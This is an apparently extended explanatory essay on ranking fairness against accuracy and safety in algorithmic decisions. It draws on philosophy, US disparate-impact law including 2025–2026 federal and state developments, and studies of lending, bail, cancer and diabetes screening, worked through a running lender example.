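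### Green's wider frame

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green accepts the impossibility theorems as mathematics but objects to their framing of fairness. The theorems apply to a single decision point, with base rates and consequences already fixed. Within that frame, a decision-maker either treats people with equal scores alike, which perpetuates existing inequality, or treats them differently to offset it. Green calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness and proposes substantive algorithmic fairness, which starts from the inequality behind the data.

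A reformer can therefore also work on the social conditions that produce different base rates, or change the decision so that it does less harm to people who are already worse off. For pretrial risk scores, changing the decision could mean detaining fewer people, which makes a false positive less damaging. In the lender's case, a reformer would ask why half of B's applicants are in the bottom band and what happens to applicants after a refusal. A small starter loan or a second review might matter more to a refused applicant than the choice between equal opportunity and demographic parity. Penn and Patty also treat the stakes as a design choice, but they use them to make the statistical criteria compatible, whereas Green wants to reduce how much depends on the score.

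The weakness of this reply is that the lender must still decide today's 200 applications and cannot change B's base rate before doing so. Offering smaller loans would still require a rule for who gets them. Green's argument is strongest for governments and large institutions, which can change how a decision affects people. A bank employee setting a threshold on a vendor's score has fewer options and still faces the conflict between criteria.

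## Where fairness ranks against accuracy

A lender that has chosen a fairness criterion still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. It can set a hard limit on the gap between groups, or penalize the gap and choose how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy. It can also limit the loss of accuracy instead, and make the gap as small as possible within that limit.

### Three orderings

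A fairness limit puts fairness first, and a weight puts neither goal first. An accuracy floor puts accuracy first, because the lender minimises the gap only among rules that perform well enough. Zafar and colleagues write the floor as

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

Here L(θ*) is the loss of the best unconstrained model, and γ is the extra loss the designer will accept, as a fraction of L(θ*). If γ is zero, fairness only breaks ties between equally accurate models.

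Nobody can tell from a single decision rule which ordering produced it. A demographic parity limit of 10 points, a squared penalty with a weight of 0.01 and a minimum value of 64 all lead the lender to approve 60 people in A and 50 in B. They lead to different approval decisions when conditions change. Suppose the middle band's repayment chance rises from 0.6 to 0.65 in a good year and falls to 0.55 in a bad one, and the lender keeps the same settings.

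| Setting | Ordinary year | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 10 points | gap 10, value 64 | gap 10, value 68 | gap 10, value 60 |
| Squared penalty, weight 0.01 | gap 10, value 64 | gap 15, value 69.5 | gap 5, value 59.5 |
| Value of at least 64 | gap 10, value 64 | gap 0, value 65 | no rule qualifies |

In the good year, turning away someone in A's middle band costs 0.3 instead of 0.2. The lender with a limit pays the higher price and keeps the gap at 10 points. The lender with a penalty buys less fairness because it has become dearer. The lender with a floor closes the gap completely, since it can do so and still earn 64. Putting profit first therefore produces the fairest result of the three that year. In the bad year the same lender is stuck, because even the original rule earns only 62. (A floor set as a percentage of the best attainable value, like the one Zafar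 and his co-authors use, always leaves at least one rule.)

Zafar and colleagues also allow a separate floor for each person. A designer can use these floors to require the fair model to accept everyone the unconstrained model accepts, which rules out levelling down. The lender could then narrow the gap only by approving people from B's bottom band, at a loss of 0.4 per point instead of 0.2. Reaching a 10-point gap this way leaves a value of 60, not 64. Likewise, in their tests on census and bank-marketing records, models with individual floors accepted more people from both groups but were less accurate at the same ratio of acceptance rates. Under an ordinary fairness limit, the models for the bank data closed the gap only by rejecting people from the favoured group.

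### Lexical priority and side constraints

John Rawls ranked his principles of justice so that a later one matters only once those before it are "either fully met or do not apply", a definition Whitfield quotes in *The Priority of Liberty*. Rawls called this lexical priority, and it is attractive because nobody has to balance one principle against another. Basic liberties such as freedom of speech come first and "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", according to Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*. Robert Taylor adds that they can't be restricted for other benefits, however large.

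A constraint with a tolerance of zero works like this. The lender considers only the rules with no gap and picks the most valuable, which is worth 62. A constraint with a tolerance of 10 points works differently. If one rule has a 10-point gap and is worth 64, and another has no gap and is worth 63.9, the lender must choose the first. Fairness therefore outranks accuracy only above the 10-point limit, where no amount of accuracy can compensate for the gap. Within the limit, only accuracy counts, and the lender would not use fairness even to choose between two rules of equal worth. A designer who wants smaller gaps to count has to add a penalty as well as the limit.

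Robert Nozick took the anti-consequentialist side of Rawls's theory further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. He treated rights as side constraints, which means that nobody may do anything that would violate another person's rights, according to course notes from Pomona College. A hard constraint has a similar form because it rules out options without adding to any option's score.

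But a side constraint protects each person separately, while a gap limit applies to a total. Whether the lender may approve a sixty-first person in A depends on how many people it has approved in B, and an 11-point gap violates no individual applicant's rights. Someone who starts from individual rights might even object to the limit, because it keeps 20 people in A's middle band from getting loans that equally safe applicants in B receive.

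Nozick's critics have also questioned the strictness of his constraints. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Defenders of a strict fairness limit face the same difficulty, because good reasons to care about a gap do not by themselves show that no gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

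### Does a hard constraint make fairness priceless?

One argument holds that a designer who imposes a hard constraint has already taken that extreme view:

1. Under a hard constraint, no gain in performance can make a violation admissible.
2. If no gain can buy a thing, its price is infinite.
3. So a designer who makes fairness a hard constraint treats it as priceless.

The first premise is true by definition, so any objection has to be to the second.

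One reply is that somebody chose the lender's tolerance of 10 points. A tolerance of 5 points would have lowered the value from 64 to 63, and whoever set the limit did not give up that one unit. The shadow price at the limit is 0.2 per point, which is finite and rather low. Someone who thought fairness was worth any loss of value would have set the tolerance at zero.

The shadow price may not show how much the designer values fairness, though this reply assumes it does. The price can result from a rule without being the reason for choosing it. The lender might have copied the 10 points from a contract or a regulator before anybody knew the shadow price. In that case, the 0.2 depends on this year's applicants, and it would be 0.3 in the good year and 0.1 in the bad one without any change in anyone's values.

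Knowing when a designer would revise the tolerance would show whether they are trading fairness against accuracy. A designer who loosens it whenever the shadow price per point exceeds 0.25 has set an exchange rate between the two and is using the constraint to apply it. If they would keep the limit at any loss of accuracy they can foresee, the shadow price is not evidence of their values. Most designers are probably somewhere in between, and would ignore a rise to 0.3 but reconsider the tolerance at 30.

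Making fairness a hard constraint does not by itself show that fairness ranks above accuracy. The constraint stops an engineer from trading fairness for accuracy while training the model, but the people who set the limit may have already made such a trade, or may make one later.

### Disparate impact as a legal ordering

US employment law contains a more elaborate ordering. An employer can be liable for disparate impact if a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others, even if the employer meant no harm. The Supreme Court recognised this liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

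Congress amended the governing statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
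3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less impact.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to housing, and some states apply it to loans, so the 200 applicants can serve as the test case.

The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. VerBruggen (2026), in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, describes it as a rule of thumb for when a difference is large enough to matter, and notes that tests of statistical significance are also common. B's approval rate is 62.5% of A's, so the lender would have to explain the difference. A designer who makes the 80% ratio a hard constraint in training prohibits differences that, under the rule, would only need to be explained.

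Accuracy matters at the second step. If the score predicts repayment, the lender has a good defence, and the gap can stay unless someone finds a better option. Fairness matters again at the third step, where it breaks ties among practices that serve the lender about equally well. The scheme is therefore closest to the accuracy floor. It is unsettled how large γ may be, meaning how much worse an alternative can perform and still count as one.

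Fairness can serve as a tie-breaker only when models are equally accurate. This often happens in machine learning, because models can have the same overall accuracy while making their mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose the lender's original model relies on credit card history, and a rival model uses rent payments instead. Both use a threshold of one half for everyone. The rival predicts better in B, where it finds ten people in the bottom band who each have a 0.7 chance of repaying. It predicts worse in A, where it can identify only 20 people below the top band worth approving, each with a 0.55 chance of repaying.

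| | Original model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 80 | 70 |
| Approved in B | 50 | 60 |
| Value from A | 46 | 42 |
| Value from B | 22 | 26 |
| Total value | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong decisions out of 200 | 52 | 52 |
| B's approval rate as a share of A's | 62.5% | 85.7% |

Unlike ordinary training, the third step gives the lender a reason to look for the rival and prefer it, because switching reduces the gap from 30 points to 10 without reducing accuracy.

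The burden of proof determines who has to search for a less discriminatory alternative, so it can affect fairness's rank as much as the wording of the legal test does. Under a rule New Jersey adopted in December 2025, the person complaining has to show in most settings that such an alternative exists, but in housing and home lending the lender has to show that none does. The law firm Holland & Knight, which has analysed the rule for lenders, gives the example of a lender that refuses loans on homes worth less than $75,000. The lender may be able to prove that it loses money on small loans, but it must then prove that no fairer policy would protect its profits, and proving a negative is hard. When nobody has searched for a rival model, the side with the burden loses.

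### The federal retreat

The federal government has spent the past two years trying to undo this ordering. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", the National Law Review reports. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its offices to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers who had filed them could still sue on their own, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*.

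The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its June 9, 2026 opinion that the EEOC's 1978 hiring guidelines, which explain how to detect disparate impact and justify a test that causes it, are unconstitutional. The office argued mainly that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and that an employer who can be liable for effects alone will protect itself by making decisions based on race. It reasoned that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers into doing so either.

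To avoid that result, the Office of Legal Counsel reads each step in the employer's favour. A practice counts as a business necessity if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job related. The alternative has to be equally effective, including in cost, and if that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. This sets γ at zero. On the traditional reading, a smaller gap is worth having for its own sake when the employer loses nothing by it. The Office instead treats the gap as evidence of intent, because an employer who turns down such an improvement probably wanted the disparity. Fairness between groups then has no rank of its own, since only intent matters legally.

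Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects this account in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law does not force employers to favour anyone, because it forbids only unjustified impact and protects workers of every race and sex equally. She gives the example of women whom a trucking company turned down because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

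The three steps support Burrows on what the law requires, since an employer with a valid test and no good alternative may keep using the test despite the gap in results. They do less to address the worry about incentives, because an employer might still adjust its hiring by race to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit that it would have won. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The example shows that the pressure can be real, but one city is weak evidence of how employers generally behave.

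The opinion also lacks the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The agency had planned to finish in November and put the rule into effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Existing obligations generally remain until the rule takes effect. Withdrawal would not clearly help employers, because they would lose the safe harbour that the guidelines give to properly validated tests but keep the liability, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.

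Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that in November the EEOC sent the White House another final rule, which would end the annual reports that larger employers file on the race and sex of their workforce. This less prominent change could matter more to anyone measuring a gap between groups, because an employer without demographic records cannot check a fairness limit, set a fairness weight or compare two models' gaps.

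California, Illinois and New Jersey are moving the other way and have written disparate-impact liability into their own law. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, argues that these protections remain legal and enforceable, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. A lender or employer that operates nationally may therefore need to rank fairness and accuracy one way to satisfy federal officials and another way to satisfy New Jersey.

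### When separate thresholds are unlawful

Most of the lender's cheapest fair rules approve people in A and B at different scores. If A and B are races or sexes, these rules treat people differently because of race or sex, which US law calls disparate treatment. In 1991 Congress barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. New Jersey presses hardest of any state for smaller gaps, but its law also forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so lenders there are not free to close the gaps by any means they like.

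Adjusting the outcome after seeing the results is also risky. In the New Haven case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the exam violated Title VII. The city had acted because of race without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

Governments also face a constitutional limit. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that judges treat government decisions based explicitly on race or sex as suspect and scrutinize them more closely. The exceptions have since narrowed. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts race-based measures only as a remedy for specific past discrimination. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action in mid-2026, although Mondaq's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance, Marking Further Shift Toward Neutral Employment Decision-Making* (2026) notes that Supreme Court precedent still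 permits some narrowly tailored plans. Thresholds that differ by neighbourhood income or school poverty carry less legal risk because they do not classify anyone by race or sex.

Banning separate thresholds can increase the value a lender loses by satisfying the four-fifths rule. With separate thresholds, the lender gives up 3.5 units of value and keeps 64.5. If it must treat everyone with the same score alike, it has to approve about 41% of the bottom band in both groups, and the value falls to 56.5. The loss more than triples to 11.5 units, although more people in each group get loans.

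Zafar and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using group membership in training but not in decisions. Whether that is enough depends on how courts treat purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral action intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could apply to a lender who picked the rent-payment model for its smaller gap, since the lender would be approving ten fewer people in A for a reason connected with race. But a lender who refused the model could lose at the third step of a disparate-impact claim. VerBruggen, who supports the office's opinion, concedes that nobody knows exactly how courts will apply existing doctrine to algorithms.

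### How much accuracy fairness costs

The dispute over rank matters less if fairness turns out to be cheap. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The researchers compared racial and ethnic groups.
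- San Jose, California, cannot inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. They compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. They compared students who were old for their grade with the rest.
- The crowdfunding site DonorsChoose hosts school projects that may go unfunded. The researchers imagined a scheme to help 1,000 of them, and compared schools by poverty level.

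They measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected who turned out to have the problem. Their fairness criterion was equal opportunity, which requires that people with the problem be equally likely to get help whatever their group. When the models were not corrected, white people in Johnson County who would return to jail were about 50% more likely to be selected than others who would, and the disparity among students was as high as 250%.

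The researchers corrected the disparities by setting a separate cutoff for each group while keeping the total number of places fixed. They chose the cutoffs using one period's data and tested them on the next, as a real agency would have to. The disparities shrank substantially. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The results for the students are less certain because there were only a few periods to test.

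Rodolfa and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they did not test it. When the number of places is fixed, every adjustment swaps somebody in one group for somebody in another, and any loss of accuracy comes from the difference between their chances of having the problem. When there are few places, the cutoff is high, and many people on both sides of it have the problem. A small shift in each group's cutoff can then close the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy.

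If the lender had only 70 loans to give, they would all go to the top of its three bands, and 90% of the borrowers would repay. Equal opportunity would move about 12 of those loans from A's top band to B's middle band, and the share who repay would fall to 85%. It would fall by five points because borrowers just above the cutoff have a 0.9 chance of repaying and those just below it have a 0.6 chance, with nobody in between.

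Rodolfa and his co-authors expect fairness to reduce accuracy more where places are less scarce or where the data predict much better for one group than another. Evidence from other settings supports this. In Hardt, Price and Srebro's credit score study, demographic parity cost nearly a third of the maximum profit, over four times as much as equal opportunity. In Cruz and Hardt's example, nearly all the lost accuracy came from closing the last 5 points of the gap. The loss therefore depends heavily on the fairness criterion and on how large a gap is allowed.

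When closing the gap between groups sacrifices almost no accuracy, all three orderings lead to much the same decisions. A lender that puts accuracy first can close the gap without falling below its accuracy floor, and one that uses a weighted objective needs only a small weight on fairness. The ranking matters mainly when a designer wants exact equality, or wants equal approval rates despite very different base rates.

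The Johnson County results give less hope of finding an equally accurate and fairer model by searching. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many models of different types, and every one had a significant racial disparity before correction. Combining the best model for each group did not help either. Hispanic residents were only about 11% of the population, and the method worked poorly for them, probably because it chose their model on too little evidence. Setting a separate cutoff for each racial group did work, but it is legally the most doubtful option for a county government. However, these models differed mainly in type and settings, while the lender's rival model was fairer because it used different information. A search that includes new data may therefore be more likely to succeed.

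### Accuracy against biased records

All these measures of loss compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and give crime as an example. Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor offences such as drug use. A model trained to predict arrests will then overstate the risk of crime for the group that police arrest more readily, but it will look accurate because the test data contain the same bias.

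The same thing could happen to the lender. Suppose its staff gave borrowers in A three months to catch up after a missed payment but immediately recorded borrowers in B as having defaulted. Given the same three months, ten more of the 50 people in B's bottom band would have repaid, so their true repayment chance is 0.5, not 0.3, and a loan to one of them breaks even.

| Rule | Value according to the records | Actual value |
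|---|---|---|
| Original: 80 in A, 50 in B | 68 | 68 |
| 50 in each group | 62 | 62 |
| 80 in each group | 56 | 68 |

According to the records, approving 80 people in each group reduces value by 12 units, but in fact it doesn't reduce value at all. The bias also leads the lender to the wrong remedy. Under exact demographic parity, a lender relying on the records would approve 50 people in each group, taking loans away from 30 people in A. It could instead have given loans to 30 more people in B without losing any value. If the true chance in B's bottom band were 0.6, approving 80 people in each group would be worth 74 units, and the fairness constraint could have raised profits.

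An accuracy floor is especially vulnerable to this error. A lender that required a value of at least 64 on its records would reject the 80-and-80 rule, although the rule's actual value is 68. Such a lender would be giving priority to agreement with its own past records.

Label bias also affects the choice of criterion. Zafar and colleagues think that equal approval rates make more sense when past decisions were biased, and comparing error rates when the outcomes are reliable. Equal opportunity would not protect the lender's applicants, because the ten people whom the staff wrongly recorded as defaulters do not count as repayers.

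Even so, a designer cannot assume that a constraint only appears to reduce accuracy. If the records are right, lending to B's bottom band loses money, and many of those borrowers default. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, since the biased record is often the only one available. They suggest predicting outcomes that are less open to discretion, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences. The lender has a better option than most designers because it can give a sample of new borrowers in both groups the same three months to repay and count how many do.

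## Where fairness ranks against safety

Putting fairness above performance is harder to justify in bail decisions or cancer screening, where a mistake can lead to someone's death, than in lending, where a bad loan mostly costs the lender money. Much of the sharpest criticism of fairness constraints comes from cases where lives are at stake.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

Many US judges see a risk score before deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and four co-authors treat this decision as a constrained optimisation problem. The aim is to maximise

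violent crimes prevented − c × people detained

while meeting a fairness criterion. Here c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. With no fairness criterion, the best rule detains everyone whose chance of committing a violent crime is above c. The researchers prove that each value of c corresponds to one detention rate. They could therefore fix the rate at 30%, the share of defendants that COMPAS rated medium or high risk, without deciding what a day in jail is worth.

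They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants, and counted someone as dangerous if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model, without race as an input, because it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. For each criterion they then found the safest rule, which uses a separate threshold for each group, as it does in lending. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

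| Criterion | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity: equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A "low-risk" detainee is someone the safest unconstrained rule would release. Because the number of detainees is fixed, jailing each low-risk detainee means releasing a more dangerous defendant. Under demographic parity, about five in every 100 defendants are low-risk detainees, and another five are released in their place.

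The safest rule created large racial disparities. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The researchers do not say which rule a county should choose, although they cite US courts' suspicion of race-specific thresholds as a reason to favour a single one. Their figures are all for exact equality. In Cruz and Hardt's example, most of the lost accuracy came from closing the last five points of the gap, so a county that tolerated a small gap might see a much smaller rise in crime.

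### What the crime figures leave out

The data record arrests, not crimes, so they may contain label bias. The researchers raise this problem but argue that it is smaller for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested is close to the mix that victims describe.

Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that if no data fairly represent serious crime, nobody has a basis for predicting it, and that predicting "any arrest" is no substitute. But she also rejects equalising predictions across groups, because a designer who doesn't know how often each group really offends cannot tell whether the adjusted predictions are any closer to the truth.

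The formula also counts only immediate effects and treats every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a parent who is their children's only caregiver does more harm than jailing someone without children. In their later review, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold can be the wrong policy when wider effects outweigh the immediate ones. For example, a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. They doubt that the usual fairness criteria would produce such benefits and think the criteria could make matters worse.

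Finally, the judge in this model can only jail or release. The Broward researchers mention supervision in the community as an alternative, and Mayson argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support wherever it can. A high score would then do less harm to the person scored, and racial differences in scores would matter less. This is the most serious objection to the 9% figure, which measures the safety lost to parity only where a county has no option between jail and release. The objection is less useful to a judge who has to decide today and has no such programme.

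### Levelling down

Parity moves harm from some people to others in Broward County, but elsewhere it can add harm without removing any. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to this kind of levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. The lender's best rule under exact demographic parity has this effect, since it refuses 30 creditworthy applicants in A and gives B no extra loans.

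Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designer can flag more Black patients whose risk is borderline, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and part of the gap remains. The designer can still close the rest of the gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but then more cancers go unnoticed and no Black patient is better off.

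Standard methods do this because a group fairness criterion requires equal rates but doesn't set their level. Designers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion, and changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. In the lender's case, refusing someone in A's middle band lowers expected accuracy by 0.2, while approving someone in B's bottom band lowers it by 0.4.

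Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from the Fairlearn and AIF360 toolkits. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. A user could easily miss this because fairness reports usually give only the difference between the groups, not each group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

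They accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A college that spends lavishly on men's sport may be unable to spend as much on women's, so a fair budget has to cut the men's. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid integrating them. The losses in the first two cases, unlike the one in Jackson, were a means to a further gain for the disadvantaged group.

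Lending resembles the college budget only if money is scarce. If the lender could make only a fixed number of loans, each refusal in A would free one for B. In the example it has no such limit, so the refusals achieve only equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still defend them, but few would defend the missed cancers that way.

### Diabetes screening and the purpose of a constraint

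A fairness constraint can also harm people in both groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show this with diabetes screening in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. A test can catch the disease early but takes time and money, and they assume it benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. They estimated risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, using survey data on 18,000 US adults.

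With one threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. They would miss under 0.1% of Asian patients who have diabetes, compared with 1.7% of white patients who have it. Equalising either rate requires different thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold for Asian patients | Threshold for white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each patient | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | about 2.5% | about 1% |
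| Equal false negative rates | 2.5% | 0.9% |

Under both equal-rate rules, an Asian patient with a 2% risk goes without a useful test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk gets one that is not worth the trouble. Because the number of tests is not limited, neither loss benefits anyone else. Leaving race and ethnicity out of the model would cause similar harm, with about 14% of Asian patients missing a useful test and about 9% of white patients having an unnecessary one.

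Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ask whether a fairness constraint is an end in itself or a means to better outcomes. Someone who treats it as an end thinks that certain ways of deciding, such as judging a patient by race, are wrong whatever their results. Someone who treats it as a means considers it a rule of thumb and would drop it where it makes outcomes worse. They consider both views defensible in principle, but want people who impose a constraint to acknowledge its downsides.

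For diabetes, they doubt that the results justify requiring equal error rates. They are less sure that leaving out race is unjustified, because a model that uses race might encourage false beliefs about innate differences between racial groups and deepen distrust of doctors.

This distinction does not determine whether a constraint should be hard. An institution could adopt a hard limit purely as a means, because outsiders can check a limit more easily than a weight. But it would then need to review the results and be willing to change the limit.

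Most people may value fairness without treating it as absolute. In one poll, 144 Americans chose how to divide free rides to court between Black and white residents, the same choice as in *Learning to Be Fair*. An equal split would get 710 more people to court, and the most efficient split would get 730 more. Only 19% chose the most efficient split.

### Criteria that leave every goal worse served

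Causal fairness criteria depend on what would have happened to a person under a different decision, or if they had belonged to a different group. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, tested five of them on a simulated college with 100,000 applicants and a limited number of places. They considered decision-makers who all want more graduates but differ in how much they value admitting students from an underrepresented group.

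For each criterion, they found the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class, so all these decision-makers would prefer that other policy, however they weighed the two goals. The researchers also proved that, for four of the five criteria and under mild conditions, this happens for almost every possible population of applicants, with exceptions only when there is an exact coincidence.

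Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups, first among applicants who would graduate if admitted and second among those who would not. With two groups, an efficient policy sets one threshold for each. Under the first requirement, one threshold determines the other, and the number of places then fixes both. The second requirement will therefore be met only by chance. The researchers prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

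Counterfactual fairness is more restrictive. It requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same if their race had been different, even if that had changed their schooling and test scores. The highest chance any applicant has must therefore equal the average chance of all the applicants that person might have been in the other group. The average can equal the maximum only if all those applicants have the maximum chance too. If the change of race could have led to any test score, everybody must have the same chance, and the college has to admit students by lottery.

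The fifth criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, compares how many rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. Efficient policies can satisfy it, but not in certain common cases where the underrepresented group has a lower graduation rate.

The lender's equalized odds rule has the same defect. It is worth 61.8 and gives B 50 loans. If the lender instead kept all its original approvals and added ten people from B's bottom band, the value would be 64 and B would get 60 loans. Anyone who cares about both profit and loans to B, whatever weight they give each, should prefer the second rule.

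These policies are worse for everyone with a particular kind of preference, but not for every applicant. Some students get in only because of the lottery. The theorem also gives no reason for a change of mind to somebody who thinks race should never influence admissions by any route, since that person's preferences are not among those it covers. It is a strong argument against using these criteria as a means to diversity or better results. (The Broward, diabetes and admissions studies also share a co-author, Sharad Goel, so they are not three independent groups reaching the same view.)

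### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose replacing equality with a minimum rate constraint. Every group must reach a stated floor, for example in its approval rate or true positive rate. The lender can no longer meet the requirement by lowering group A's rate, so it has to raise group B's.

| Minimum approval rate | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points | Value | Expected defaults |
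|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 30 | 68 | 31 |
| 60% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 64 | 38 |
| 70% | 80 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 56 | 52 |

A floor of 80% closes the gap with a value of 56, compared with 62 when the lender levels down. The value is six units lower with the floor, but 60 more people get loans.

The pattern was similar on the Adult income data. As the floor rose, the rate of favourable predictions for women climbed until it reached the men's rate, and then both rose together. The resulting models were generally less accurate than ordinary ones with the same gap between the two rates. A lower floor reduced accuracy less, and a model that raised the women's rate only as far as ordinary demographic parity would, while leaving the men's rate unchanged, was more accurate than one that enforced parity. The researchers measured these frontiers on training data to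 avoid noise, so the results may overstate how well the method performs.

*Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) describes a related approach that doesn't require choosing a floor. The approach makes the worst-off group's result as good as possible, then the next worst, and so on. Researchers have applied it to models whose accuracy differs between groups. It cannot level down, because it gives up a gain for one group only when that gain would hurt a group that is doing worse.

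Floors have two weaknesses. First, a floor of 50% would leave the lender's 30-point gap unchanged, which will not satisfy anyone who cares how the groups compare. Second, a favourable decision does not always benefit the person who receives it. Raising the screening rate for white patients would only give more of them a test they do not need, and borrowers in B's bottom band have a 70% chance of default, which can leave them in serious trouble.

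### Three requirements that cannot all hold

Suppose a regulator limits the lender to 40 expected defaults, to protect borrowers from debts they cannot repay. The lender must also close the demographic parity gap completely, and it has promised to approve everyone its original rule would approve.

It can meet any two of these requirements. The original rule keeps the promise and has 31 expected defaults. Approving 50 people in each group closes the gap with 19. Approving 80 in each group closes the gap and keeps the promise, but the 30 extra loans in B add 21 defaults, for a total of 52. No rule meets all three, so at least one requirement has to give way:

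| Requirement that gives way | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected defaults | Gap in points | Current approvals withdrawn | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 80 | 62.9 | 40 | 17.1 | 0 | 62.9 |
| At most 40 defaults | 80 | 80 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Nobody now approved refused | 69.1 | 69.1 | 40 | 0 | 10.9 | 58.2 |

If a lender keeps its current approvals, putting safety first therefore leaves a gap of 17.1 points, while putting fairness first means accepting 52 defaults. The first row has the highest value, but the lender cannot decide on value alone, because the three requirements are not meant to protect its profit.

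### Ranking the requirements

One way to resolve the conflict is to give the requirements a strict order, as in Rawls's lexical priority. The lender solves the problem in stages:

1. Find the smallest possible breach of the most important requirement.
2. Hold that breach fixed, and find the smallest possible breach of the next requirement.
3. Continue down the list, then choose the most valuable rule among those left.

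*Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) describes a procedure of this kind for controlling machines. The lender can meet any two of its three requirements together, so it meets the first two in the order fully and falls short only on the third. The result therefore depends only on which requirement is ranked last.

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that people generally find it easier to rank goals than to give them numerical weights. But a natural ranking does not always exist. Only two of the paper's four goals have an obvious order, so its experiments use two different rankings.

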